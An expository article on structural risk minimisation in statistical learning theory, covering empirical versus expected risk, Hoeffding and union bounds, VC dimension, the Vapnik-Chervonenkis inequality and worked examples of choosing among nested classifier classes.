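# Structural risk minimisation and the estimation of risk from training data

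## Expected risk, empirical risk and why training error misleads

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is a rule for choosing a classifier when data are limited. A classifier assigns a label to each input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a digit from 0 to 9 to a scanned handwritten character. SRM adds each candidate's error on the training data to a penalty for the richness of the set of classifiers it came from, then selects the candidate with the smallest sum. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the rule as part of statistical learning theory. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the field began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s after the arrival of the support vector machine, a widely used classification method. Like its rivals, SRM assumes that a learner can freely reread and copy the training examples,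 which is not possible with quantum states.

Training error counts a model's mistakes on real examples, and it is natural to choose the model that makes the fewest. This often works, so the need for the penalty is not obvious. When it fails, we can state the reason exactly with a little probability theory.

### The learning problem

Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), describes learning with three components. A generator draws inputs x independently from a fixed but unknown probability distribution. A supervisor assigns each input a label y according to a second distribution, also fixed and unknown. A learning machine can implement any function in a given set. For classification, these functions are classifiers, and the task is to use n labelled examples to choose the one that best approximates the supervisor's answers.

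The supervisor's answers can be partly random for two reasons, according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf. People who label emails by hand make mistakes, so some training labels are wrong. The input also does not always determine the label. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that guesses sex from height will be wrong about at least 40% of people that height, however much data it is trained on.

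To compare classifiers, one needs a loss, a number for how bad each answer is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The expected risk of a classifier f, written R(f), is its average loss over the unknown distribution. With 0-1 loss, this is the probability that f mislabels a new case. The aim is to make R(f) small, but no one can calculate it without knowing the distribution.

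What one can calculate is the empirical risk, the average loss on a sample:

Rₙ(f) = (number of the n examples that f labels wrongly) / n

Empirical risk measured on the training set is the training error. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the classifier in the class with the lowest training error, in the hope that its expected risk will also be close to the lowest in the class. The method is much older than its name. Vapnik points out that least squares and maximum likelihood, both standard in classical statistics, are instances of it.

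The set-up assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that new cases come from that same distribution. The examples are then called independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d." Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider this assumption safe for handwritten digits collected from many writers. They consider it heavily violated in drug discovery, where chemists label only a few compounds because testing is expensive, and choose those compounds carefully.

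The assumption that training examples and new cases are drawn independently from the same distribution can fail in two ways. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that if the training examples depend on one another, the empirical risk may approach the expected risk more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or not at all. If the new cases come from another distribution, the empirical risk estimates the expected risk on the training distribution, not on the new one. Using a classifier can itself cause this second failure. A classifier that predicts congestion on a network link from past traffic may be accurate until engineers use its predictions to reroute the traffic, which makes them wrong.

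*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, makes the more radical complaint that the i.i.d. framework is "broken beyond repair" for evaluating generative AI. Its main reason is that a good test of such a system should use examples deliberately unlike anything in the training data. This does not invalidate the mathematics, since performance on such examples is a different quantity from average loss over one distribution. But the guarantees below assume independent examples from a single source, so they do not cover deliberately novel cases, and training error can mislead even when that assumption holds.

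### A classifier fixed in advance

Suppose someone chooses a classifier f before seeing any data, then tests it on n examples. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *A framework for supervised learning*, give a short proof that the empirical risk of f is an unbiased estimate of its expected risk. Each example scores 1 if f is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the expected value of each score is the probability that f is wrong, which is R(f). The empirical risk is the average of the n scores, so its expected value is also R(f).

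How far off is a single estimate likely to be? Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, gives an answer that holds for every distribution:

P( |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the estimate misses by ε or more. To turn this into a margin of error, set the right side equal to a small tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε:

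ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043. So if a classifier mislabels 120 of 1,000 examples, we can estimate that its expected risk is between 0.077 and 0.163, using a procedure that is right at least 95% of the time. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The margin does not depend on the number of features, the complexity of f, or the distribution of the data. It requires only independent examples and a classifier fixed before they were drawn. ERM always breaks the second condition because it uses the examples to choose the classifier.

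### A classifier chosen because it fits

If 1,000 classifiers each label every possible input "yes" or "no" by tossing a fair coin, each has an expected risk of 0.5. When all of them are scored on the same 100 training examples, they make 50 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that any particular classifier makes 34 or fewer errors is about 1 in 1,100, but the best of the 1,000 will typically make about 34.

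ERM chooses that one. Its training error is 0.34, and a careless user who applies Hoeffding's inequality with n = 100 gets a margin of 0.136, bounds the expected risk at 0.476, and concludes with 95% confidence that the classifier beats guessing. On new cases it will be wrong half the time. The sample was sound, and each of the 1,000 training errors was an unbiased estimate of 0.5. The mistake was to pick the lowest and treat it as if it were the only one. Abu-Mostafa gives a simpler example in lecture slides for a course at Caltech. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads every time with probability about 0.1%, but if 1,000 coins are tossed ten times each, the chance that at least one of them does so is over 60%.

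Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, attributes the proof's failure to a loss of independence. The examples are still independent of one another, but the chosen classifier's losses are not, because the choice depended on all of the examples. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, explains the failure by noting that Hoeffding's inequality assumes the classifier stays fixed as the data vary. A learning method produces different classifiers from different data, so the argument no longer applies to the training error.

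Any bias in the training error of the chosen classifier is downward. Let g be the classifier that ERM chooses and b the classifier in the class with the lowest expected risk. ERM minimises training error, so Rₙ(g) is never larger than Rₙ(b). Because b does not depend on the sample, the expected value of Rₙ(b) is R(b), which is never larger than R(g). On average, then, the training error of g is no higher than the expected risk of b, and therefore no higher than that of g.

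Schmidt defines overfitting by the size of this gap. A classifier overfits by a margin ε if its empirical risk on the training data is more than ε below its expected risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf construct an extreme case in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. A classifier memorises the label of every training example and answers +1 to everything else. Its training error is zero, the lowest possible, so it is optimal by ERM's standard. Its expected risk is one half, however much training data it has, because a new input will almost surely not match any of the memorised ones. ERM over the class of all possible classifiers can therefore learn nothing, even on a problem this easy.

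### Paying for the choice

The first fix is to require that the estimate be close to the expected risk for every classifier in the class at once, rather than for just one. The estimate will then be close for the chosen classifier, however it was chosen.

For a class of m classifiers the calculation takes two lines. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a miss to 2 exp(−2nε²) for each one. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So

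P( |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε for at least one f in the class ) ≤ 2m exp(−2nε²)

and solving for ε as before gives

ε = √( (ln m + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The only change is the term ln m, which accounts for choosing among m classifiers. For the coin-flippers, with m = 1,000 and n = 100, the margin rises from 0.136 to 0.230. The winner's expected risk could then be as high as 0.57, so the bound no longer supports the false conclusion that the winner beats chance.

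The margin grows slowly as the number of classifiers increases, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043 for one classifier, 0.073 for a thousand and 0.094 for a million.

The property that the union bound secures has a name. A class has uniform convergence if, for a large enough sample, the empirical and expected risks of all its classifiers are probably close at once, whatever the distribution. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, borrows a phrase for the happy case from the mathematician Mikhail Belkin: "what you see is what you get". When every estimate is within ε of the truth, ERM is nearly as good as knowing the distribution. With g and b as above,

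R(g) ≤ Rₙ(g) + ε ≤ Rₙ(b) + ε ≤ R(b) + 2ε

The outer two steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one uses the fact that g has the lowest training error. So the risk of the classifier ERM chooses is at most 2ε above the lowest risk in the class. Vapnik stresses that uniform convergence is necessary as well as sufficient for ERM to be consistent, meaning that the risk of the classifier it chooses approaches the lowest in the class as the sample grows.

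The union bound is crude because it adds up failure probabilities as if no two classifiers ever failed on the same sample, whereas near-identical classifiers fail together. Sutherland calculates the effect for a neural network that occupies 100 megabytes. Such a file has 800 million bits, so the class contains up to 2 to the power of 800 million networks, and the natural logarithm of that is about 554 million. Under the bound, it takes about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with only 50% confidence, that ERM comes within 0.2 of the best network in the class. Sutherland notes that two networks count as entirely separate in the bound even if they differ by 0.00001 in one parameter and have almost the same errors.

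### Two ways to be wrong

All of this favours small classes, but a small class is useful only if it contains a good classifier, because uniform convergence guarantees only a result close to the best in the class. A class with a single classifier would minimise the margin, but that classifier would probably be a bad one.

To keep the two problems apart, compare the chosen classifier with the best that any classifier could achieve. That minimum is the Bayes risk, the error that remains because the inputs do not fully determine the labels. The distance above it is the excess risk, and it splits exactly in two:

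R(g) − Bayes risk = [R(g) − R(b)] + [R(b) − Bayes risk]

The first bracket is the estimation error, the loss from choosing on the basis of a finite sample. The second is the approximation error, the loss from confining the search to this class. More data should shrink the estimation error but does not affect the approximation error, which depends only on the class and the distribution. Many writers call these errors variance and bias, although *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cautions that the two pairs are similar but not the same.

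*Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2025), another set of course notes, includes an example that shows both errors. The task is to fit a curve to a few noisy points whose true trend is a cubic, so the loss is squared error instead of 0-1 loss. There is one class for each polynomial degree.

| Degree of polynomial | Training error | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
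| 7 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 3.08 |
| 14 | 0.00 | 778,473 |

A straight line fits both the training points and new points badly because it cannot bend, and nearly all of its excess risk is approximation error. The polynomials of degree 14 include the true cubic, so their approximation error is zero, but the fitted curve is still useless because so many other curves of that degree pass closer to the training points than the cubic does. Training error falls all the way down the column, so it can't be used to choose the degree.

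The right size for the class depends on the number of examples, since a class that works badly with 20 may be fine with 20,000. It also depends on the approximation error, which nobody can observe. The union bound measures the size of a class by counting its members, so it gives no useful margin when the class is infinite. This happens even for one of the simplest classes in use, the straight lines that divide a plane, because there are infinitely many of them and ln m is therefore infinite.

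## Capacity and the VC dimension

Two slightly different lines across a plane are different classifiers, but if no training point lies between them, they label every training point alike and have the same training error. There are only 2ⁿ ways to give n points one of two labels, so even an infinite class can produce at most 2ⁿ labelings of the sample. Most useful classes produce far fewer. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that the number of labelings can replace the number of classifiers in the union bound.

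### Counting labelings

The simplest infinite class is the set of thresholds on a line. A threshold labels every number below some cut-off "yes" and the rest "no". As the cut-off slides past n distinct points, the labeling changes only when it passes one of them, so the class produces n + 1 labelings. An interval classifier labels the numbers between two cut-offs "yes". Its "yes" points must form an unbroken run, and n points contain n(n+1)/2 such runs. Including the labeling with no "yes" points, the class produces n(n+1)/2 + 1 labelings.

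The growth function G(n) of a class is the largest number of labelings it produces on any n points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced it in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971) and gave thresholds as their first example.

| Points (n) | All labelings (2ⁿ) | Thresholds | Intervals | Lines in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
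| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 56 | 92 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 101 | 5,051 | 9,902 |

A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labeling of them. Its VC dimension, h, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. In the table, h is the largest n for which a class produces all 2ⁿ labelings. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals and 3 for lines in a plane.

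To prove that a class has VC dimension h, one must show that it shatters some set of h points but no set of h + 1. Thresholds that label everything to their left "yes" can give a single point either label, but cannot label the left of two points "no" and the right one "yes", so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals can label two points in all four ways, but cannot produce "yes, no, yes" on three, so their VC dimension is 2. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) extends this to unions of up to s intervals, whose VC dimension is 2s. It cannot be higher because alternating labels on 2s + 1 points, starting and ending with "yes", would need s + 1 intervals.

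Linear rules are the most important example. With d features, a linear rule outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b is positive, and the class of all such rules has VC dimension d + 1. The class shatters the d + 1 points consisting of the origin and the point one unit along each of the d axes. For any desired labels, write "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, then set b to half the origin's label and each weight to the label of the point on its axis. At the origin the sum is b, which has the right sign. At the point on axis i the sum is wᵢ + b, which has the same sign as wᵢ because |b| is half of |wᵢ|.

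Any d + 2 points in d dimensions have a yes/no labelling that no linear rule can produce. The proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, uses the fact that these points satisfy a linear equation whose coefficients add up to zero. The points therefore divide into two groups whose convex hulls, the smallest convex regions that contain them, overlap. A linear rule that labelled one group "yes" and the other "no" would have to give both labels in the overlap. In a plane, four points may form a quadrilateral, whose diagonals cross, so no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Otherwise, one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, and no line separates it from them.

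Linear rules also cannot shatter some smaller sets. If three points in a plane lie on a straight line, no line can separate the middle one from the other two. This does not lower the VC dimension, because the definition requires only one shattered set of each size.

### From exponential to polynomial growth

The columns of the table grow slowly once they fall behind 2ⁿ, and this is true of every class. According to the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a class of finite VC dimension h satisfies

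G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,h)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. When n is at least h, the sum is at most (en/h)ʰ, a polynomial in n of degree h. So a growth function either equals 2ⁿ for ever or becomes polynomial. Nothing in between is possible, such as growth like 2 to the power √n.

The proof sets one point aside and counts the labelings of the other n − 1. Some of these extend to the last point with only one label, others with either. The number of labelings of all n points is therefore the number on n − 1 points plus the number that extend both ways. The labelings that extend both ways cannot shatter any h points, because adding the last point would then give a shattered set of h + 1, so they form a class of VC dimension at most h − 1. Repeating the step gives the same recurrence as Pascal's triangle, and the sum above is its solution. The bound is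 exact for thresholds and intervals. For lines in a plane it is loose, allowing 176 labelings of ten points when the true maximum is 92.

This result grew out of work on a practical pattern-recognition algorithm that Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed in Moscow between 1962 and 1964, according to *Measures of Complexity* (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015), a volume in honour of Chervonenkis. They then wanted to know why a rule that made no errors in training should make few on new data. Their first answer, published in 1964, covered only finite classes and rules with no training errors, and other researchers criticised it as a very special case. They responded by introducing the growth function. They had drafted the new results by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971.

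The credit for the lemma is less clear. The 1971 paper has a slightly weaker version, in which the polynomial has degree h + 1, the first size at which shattering fails, instead of h. Norbert Sauer published the best possible bound in 1972, and Saharon Shelah published a version the same year. Bottou, in *In hindsight*, suspects that the question reached them through the 1968 announcement and a review of it by the mathematician Richard Dudley, but says this is not certain. Sauer told him that Paul Erdős had passed on the problem while visiting Calgary, but did not remember where Erdős said it came from.

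### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis inequality

G(n) cannot directly replace the number of classifiers in the union bound, because classifiers that agree on the training sample can have very different expected risks, so a labeling of the sample does not correspond to a single value of R(f). The labelings also depend on which points are in the sample, whereas the union bound needs a list fixed in advance. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved both problems by comparing the training sample with an imaginary second one.

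Their inequality holds for every distribution, provided that n is at least 2/ε²:

P( |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| > ε for at least one f in the class ) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8)

The first step of the proof introduces a "ghost" sample of n further examples from the same distribution, which is used only in the argument and never collected. Suppose that the training error of some classifier f differs from its expected risk R(f) by more than ε. The choice of f depends only on the training sample, so f can be treated as fixed when the ghost sample is drawn. Its error on the ghost sample is then within ε/2 of R(f) with probability at least one half, and when it is, its errors on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. The probability that some classifier's training error differs from its expected risk by more than ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier's errors on the two samples differ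 by at least ε/2. This second probability no longer involves expected risk, only labels on 2n examples.

The second step pairs each training example with a ghost example, tosses a coin for each pair, and swaps the two if it lands heads. All 2n examples are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping does not change the probability of a gap. With the 2n examples held fixed, only the coins are random. For a single classifier, a pair contributes 0 to the gap if the classifier is right on both examples or wrong on both. Otherwise it contributes +1 or −1, depending on the coin. The gap is the average of these n independent contributions, so by Hoeffding's inequality it reaches ε/2 in either direction with probability at most 2 exp(−nε²/8).

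The union bound finishes the proof. Classifiers that label the 2n examples identically have the same gap for every outcome of the coin flips, so there are at most G(2n) distinct cases. Their probabilities sum to at most 2 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8), and the factor of two from the first step raises the bound to 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/8). *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses swaps of this kind, while the 1971 proof averages over every reordering of the 2n examples and gets the same exponential factor.

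If h is finite, G(2n) grows polynomially in n, which is slower than the exponential factor shrinks, so the bound goes to zero as n increases. If the class shatters sets of every size, G(2n) is 2²ⁿ, and the bound is useless at any sample size.

### The penalty

Vapnik later stated the inequality with better constants and with the Sauer-Shelah bound in place of the growth function:

P( |Rₙ(f) − R(f)| > ε for at least one f in the class ) < (2en/h)ʰ exp(−nε²)

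To obtain a penalty, set the right side equal to a tolerated failure probability η and take logarithms. This gives ln η = h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − nε², and solving for ε gives

C₀ = √( [h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η] / n )

With probability at least 1 − η, every classifier in the class, including the one that ERM chooses, has an expected risk below its training error plus C₀. Later statements of the bound, such as the one in *A unified framework for Regularization Networks and Support Vector Machines* (Evgeniou, Pontil and Poggio, 1999), have ln(η/4) in place of ln η, which adds only 1.4 to the expression in square brackets.

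For linear rules, with η = 0.05, Vapnik's formula gives these penalties:

| Features | VC dimension | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.098 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.093 |

The penalty depends mainly on n/h, the number of examples per unit of VC dimension. When this ratio is below about 2.7, the penalty exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative, since a probability of error cannot be larger than 1. Raising n shrinks the penalty a little more slowly than 1/√n, because n also appears inside the logarithm. The failure probability η has little effect on the penalty. With ten features and 1,000 examples, cutting η from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the penalty only from 0.267 to 0.274.

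The formula is pessimistic about good classifiers. An empirical risk fluctuates most when the expected risk is near one half, and C₀ has to cover classifiers of that kind even if the chosen one is almost always right. Vapnik therefore gives a second bound, which measures each deviation relative to the square root of the expected risk. Write A for C₀² and r for the training error. The penalty becomes

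C₁ = 2A (1 + √(1 + r/A))

At zero training error this is 4A, or 4C₀². (Vapnik's paper prints 2C₀², but its own formula gives 4C₀².) With ten features and 10,000 examples, a linear rule that makes no training errors has an expected risk below 0.039, while the first formula gives a bound of 0.098. Ignoring the logarithm, the penalty now falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The improvement disappears as training error rises. In the same example, C₁ is 0.084 at a training error of 10% but 0.109 at 20%, which is worse than C₀. The improvement also requires a reasonably large sample, because if C₀ is above 0.25, 4C₀² is larger than C₀ and the first formula is better even when the training error is zero.

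### Capacity and the number of parameters

The class of linear rules on d features has d + 1 adjustable parameters (d weights and a constant), and its VC dimension is also d + 1. The two numbers also match for thresholds, which have one parameter, and intervals, which have two. They don't match for every class, and a class with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension.

The standard example labels a number x "yes" when sin(ωx) is positive, and ω is its only parameter. A large ω makes the wave oscillate fast enough to give suitably placed points any combination of labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest a proof that uses binary expansions. To shatter k points, we list all 2ᵏ labelings and write each point as a binary fraction whose j-th digit is 0 if the j-th labeling gives that point "yes" and 1 if it gives "no". We add a final 1 to every fraction so that a "yes" point never lands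 where the wave crosses zero. Setting ω to 2ʲπ then produces the j-th labeling.

For two points, the labelings in order are no-no, no-yes, yes-no and yes-yes. The first point is 0.11001 in binary, or 0.78125, and the second is 0.10101, or 0.65625. The points stay fixed while ω changes. With ω = 2π both sines are negative. With ω = 4π the first is negative and the second positive, with 8π the signs reverse, and with 16π both are positive. The same method works for any k, so the VC dimension is infinite. *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, gives the nearest-neighbour method as another example. This method gives each new input the label of the closest training example.

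A class can also have many parameters and a low VC dimension. If a threshold's cut-off is the sum of a thousand adjustable numbers, the class has a thousand parameters, but it still contains only thresholds, so its VC dimension is 1. Sterkenburg notes more generally that redescribing a class without altering the learning problem does not change its capacity. Writing the classifiers differently can change the number of parameters but not the VC dimension, which depends only on the labelings they produce.

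### What finite VC dimension guarantees

A class is distribution-free learnable if some method can get within any chosen ε of the lowest risk in the class, with any chosen confidence, from a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution. This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, which grew out of work by Leslie Valiant. Blumer and colleagues connected it to VC dimension. For classification with two labels and 0-1 loss, finite VC dimension, uniform convergence and distribution-free learnability are equivalent. This result is called the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. It does not extend to every learning task, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that in some tasks a method can succeed without uniform convergence.

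The VC inequality shows that finite VC dimension is enough for learning. It is also necessary. Suppose a class shatters 2n points, and the distribution draws inputs evenly from those points alone. A learner with n examples has seen at most half of them. If the true labeling was picked at random, the labels it has seen give no information about the rest, so it will be wrong on half of the unseen points on average. Its expected risk is therefore at least 1/4, even though some classifier in the class makes no errors, because the class contains every labeling of the points. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters such a set for every n, so no sample size guarantees an expected risk below 1/4 for all distributions. This argument applies to any learning method, not just ERM.

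The theorem has a technical condition that most textbooks leave out. The event that some classifier in the class has a large gap must be regular enough to have a probability. This condition cannot be dropped, although Blumer and colleagues called their version of it relatively benign. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 and a learner that always fits its training data, yet fails. When the right answer is "yes" everywhere, the learner can choose a set that contains every training point but has probability zero, and answer "yes" only there, which gives it an expected risk of 1. This happens at every sample size, on a collection of samples that no event of probability below 1 can contain. Earlier examples needed extra assumptions such as the continuum hypothesis, but this one uses only the standard axioms of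 set theory. It does not show that every learner fails on the class.

This problem does not arise for practical classes. In *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, Gupta (2026) proves that the ghost-sample step is sound whenever the classifiers depend measurably on their parameters and inputs. This is a mild requirement, which linear rules, for example, meet.

Blumer and colleagues prove that if some classifier in the class makes no errors, any method that fits the training data perfectly will have an expected risk of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ, once the number of examples reaches the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8h/ε) log₂(13/ε). For ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 6,200 examples. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, prove that the number every method needs in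 the worst case also grows in proportion to h/ε. However, Blumer and colleagues quote a lower bound of (h − 1)/(32ε), which at ε = 0.1 is about 1,800 times smaller than the upper bound when h is large. The VC dimension is therefore a much more reliable guide to how the requirement grows than to how many examples to collect.

Part of the excess comes from covering every distribution. The worst case above puts all its probability on a shattered set, and real data may be distributed very differently. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found the exact condition for uniform convergence under a single distribution. Uniform convergence holds if and only if the expected logarithm of the number of labelings that the class produces on a random sample of size n, divided by n, goes to zero as n grows. A class of infinite VC dimension can meet this condition. For instance, if the inputs take only ten values,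 no class produces more than 1,024 labelings, however large the sample.

The average depends on the distribution, which the learner does not know. The growth function avoids this by taking the largest count over all samples, and the VC dimension then replaces the growth function with an upper bound. For this reason, Evgeniou and colleagues call the VC dimension a "weak" measure of complexity and advise using the growth function directly in the rare cases where it can be calculated. *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (Kulkarni, 1989) describes a weaker requirement, under which the learner must succeed only on one known distribution or a limited family of distributions.

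One can also allow any distribution but let the number of examples depend on the classifier one hopes to match. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, so it is not distribution-free learnable. Blumer and colleagues still give a practical algorithm for it, which needs more examples when the true union has more intervals. The unions of at most s intervals form a class of VC dimension 2s, and each of these classes contains the one before.

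## How structural risk minimisation chooses a classifier

A structure is a nested sequence of classes of growing capacity, such as the unions of at most one interval, at most two, at most three and so on. To use ERM with a structure, we must pick one class before training, without knowing which best balances approximation error against estimation error. SRM leaves this choice until after training.

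Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, trace the method to chapter VI of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book on pattern recognition and to two papers that accompanied it. Some of their colleagues had doubted that a learner needs to allow for having chosen its rule from a set. In 1965 the professor Yakov Khurgin argued that if a probabilistic statement holds for every decision rule, it must hold for the one the algorithm picks. Chervonenkis replied that looking for the best rule was like going to a venereal clinic in Moscow. A person met at random in the city is very unlikely to have syphilis, but a person met in the clinic is much more likely to have it.

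### The procedure

Vapnik describes SRM as a two-step process of training within each class and then choosing between classes. With the preparation it needs, the procedure is:

1. Before seeing the data, fix a structure and give each class a share of the total failure probability.
2. In each class, find the classifier with the lowest training error.
3. Add the penalty for the class, which depends on its VC dimension, its share of the failure probability and the number of examples. The sum is the guaranteed risk.
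4. Choose the classifier with the smallest guaranteed risk.

Because the classes are nested, a classifier with one interval also belongs to the classes that allow ten or a hundred. *Understanding Machine Learning* therefore gives each classifier the penalty for the first class that contains it. Minimising the sum of training error and penalty over all classifiers at once gives the same answer as searching class by class.

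The structure has to be chosen before seeing the data. Suppose someone looks at the training set, finds a classifier that fits it well, and adds a class containing only that classifier. A class with one member has VC dimension 0 and a small penalty, so SRM will probably select it. With the 1,000 coin-flippers and 100 examples, a class containing only the winner would have a penalty of 0.136 and a guaranteed risk of 0.476, which would again lead to the false conclusion that the winner beats chance. Sterkenburg discusses a version of this trick that philosophers call the subfamily problem. He answers that the guarantees describe what will probably happen when the sample is drawn, so they apply only to structures chosen beforehand. Any such structure is valid, though some are far more useful than others.

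Even when the structure is infinite, SRM needs to examine only finitely many classes. Training error cannot fall below zero, so once one class has a guaranteed risk of 0.3, SRM can skip every class whose penalty alone is above 0.3. In a nested structure of growing capacity, this rules out every class beyond a certain point.

### Sharing out the failure probability

Each penalty has some probability of being too small, and SRM requires all of them to be large enough at the same time, because no one knows in advance which class the chosen classifier will come from.

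The union bound applies here as it did for individual classifiers. If each of K classes is allowed a failure probability of δ/K, the bounds for all the classes hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing δ by K increases the VC penalty only slightly, because the failure probability enters the penalty only through its logarithm. The division adds ln K, which is about 7 for a thousand classes, to an expression that already contains at least several times the VC dimension.

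Infinitely many classes cannot have equal shares of δ, so each class k gets a weight w(k) and a share w(k)δ. The weights add up to at most 1, so the shares add up to at most δ. *Understanding Machine Learning* suggests either w(k) = 2⁻ᵏ, which halves the weight at each step, or w(k) = 6/(π²k²), which is inversely proportional to k². Both sets of weights add up to exactly 1.

The weight w(k) adds −ln w(k) inside the penalty for class k. For example, suppose the hundredth class of a structure has VC dimension 100, and there are 10,000 examples and a total failure probability of 0.05. The penalty for this class would be 0.252 if it had the whole 0.05 to itself, 0.253 with the square weights, and 0.265 with the halving weights. In his lecture notes on model selection (*Lecture 8*), Krishnamurthy (2017) describes the square weights as a very mild preference for smaller classes. Many accounts of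 SRM leave out the weights. Sterkenburg suggests that this is because only finitely many classes can be selected at a given sample size, so the failure probability could be divided equally among them.

Weights can also express a real preference. A learner who expects a good classifier in the fifth class can give that class a larger share, provided the others get less. In the extreme case every class contains a single classifier, all the capacities are equal, and only the weights distinguish them. *Understanding Machine Learning* sets the weight of each classifier to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of its description in some fixed code, such as the compressed source of a program that computes it. (No description may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight at or below 1.) The penalty is then at most

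√( (L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.22 for a classifier with a 1,000-bit description and 0.32 for one with a 2,000-bit description. The union bound applies even though these classes are not nested.

### An example with three classes

Consider a structure of three classes: unions of at most 5, 50 and 500 intervals. Their VC dimensions are 10, 100 and 1,000. There are 10,000 training examples and the total failure probability is 0.05, so each class gets a third of that. Suppose ERM reaches training errors of 0.25, 0.05 and 0. Vapnik's penalty formula then gives:

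| VC dimension | Training error | Penalty | Guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.345 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.252 | 0.302 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

SRM chooses the classifier from the middle class. ERM over all three classes would have chosen the one from the largest class, because that classifier makes no training errors. SRM could have skipped the largest class, because no class with a VC dimension above about 155 can beat the middle class's 0.302.

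The bound of 0.302 on the chosen classifier's risk is very loose. The classifier got 500 of the 10,000 training examples wrong, and the bound allows it to get about 3,000 of the next 10,000 wrong. If this classifier had been fixed before the sample was drawn, Hoeffding's inequality would have bounded its expected risk at 0.064 with the same 500 errors. The increase from 0.064 to 0.302 allows for the search through a class of VC dimension 100 under the worst possible distribution. The true risk could be anywhere below 0.302, and the calculation gives no reason to think it is near 0.302.

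The amount by which a guaranteed risk is too high grows with the penalty, so it can change which class is chosen, whereas a uniform excess would not. With the same data and classes, Vapnik's other penalty, which adjusts for low training error, gives guaranteed risks of 0.365 and 0.346 for the two smaller classes, so the middle class is still chosen, but only narrowly. The 1971 inequality has larger constants, which raise these guaranteed risks to 0.52 and 0.76, so the smallest class is chosen instead.

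Krishnamurthy warns against making the bound part of the algorithm, as SRM does. A worst-case proof normally affects only what we can say about an algorithm, but in SRM, proving a sharper bound changes which classifier the method returns. The worst-case assumptions also make it hard for SRM to take advantage of easy problems. If some class contains a perfect classifier, the excess risk should fall like 1/n, but a rule built on a 1/√n penalty cannot easily exploit this.

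The best class also depends on the amount of data. The next table keeps the training errors at 0.25, 0.05 and 0 and changes only the number of examples. (In reality the training errors would change too, and a perfect fit would become harder to reach.)

| Examples | VC dimension 10 | VC dimension 100 | VC dimension 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.509 | 0.685 | above 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.345 | 0.302 | 0.632 |
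| 100,000 | 0.284 | 0.143 | 0.251 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.258 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

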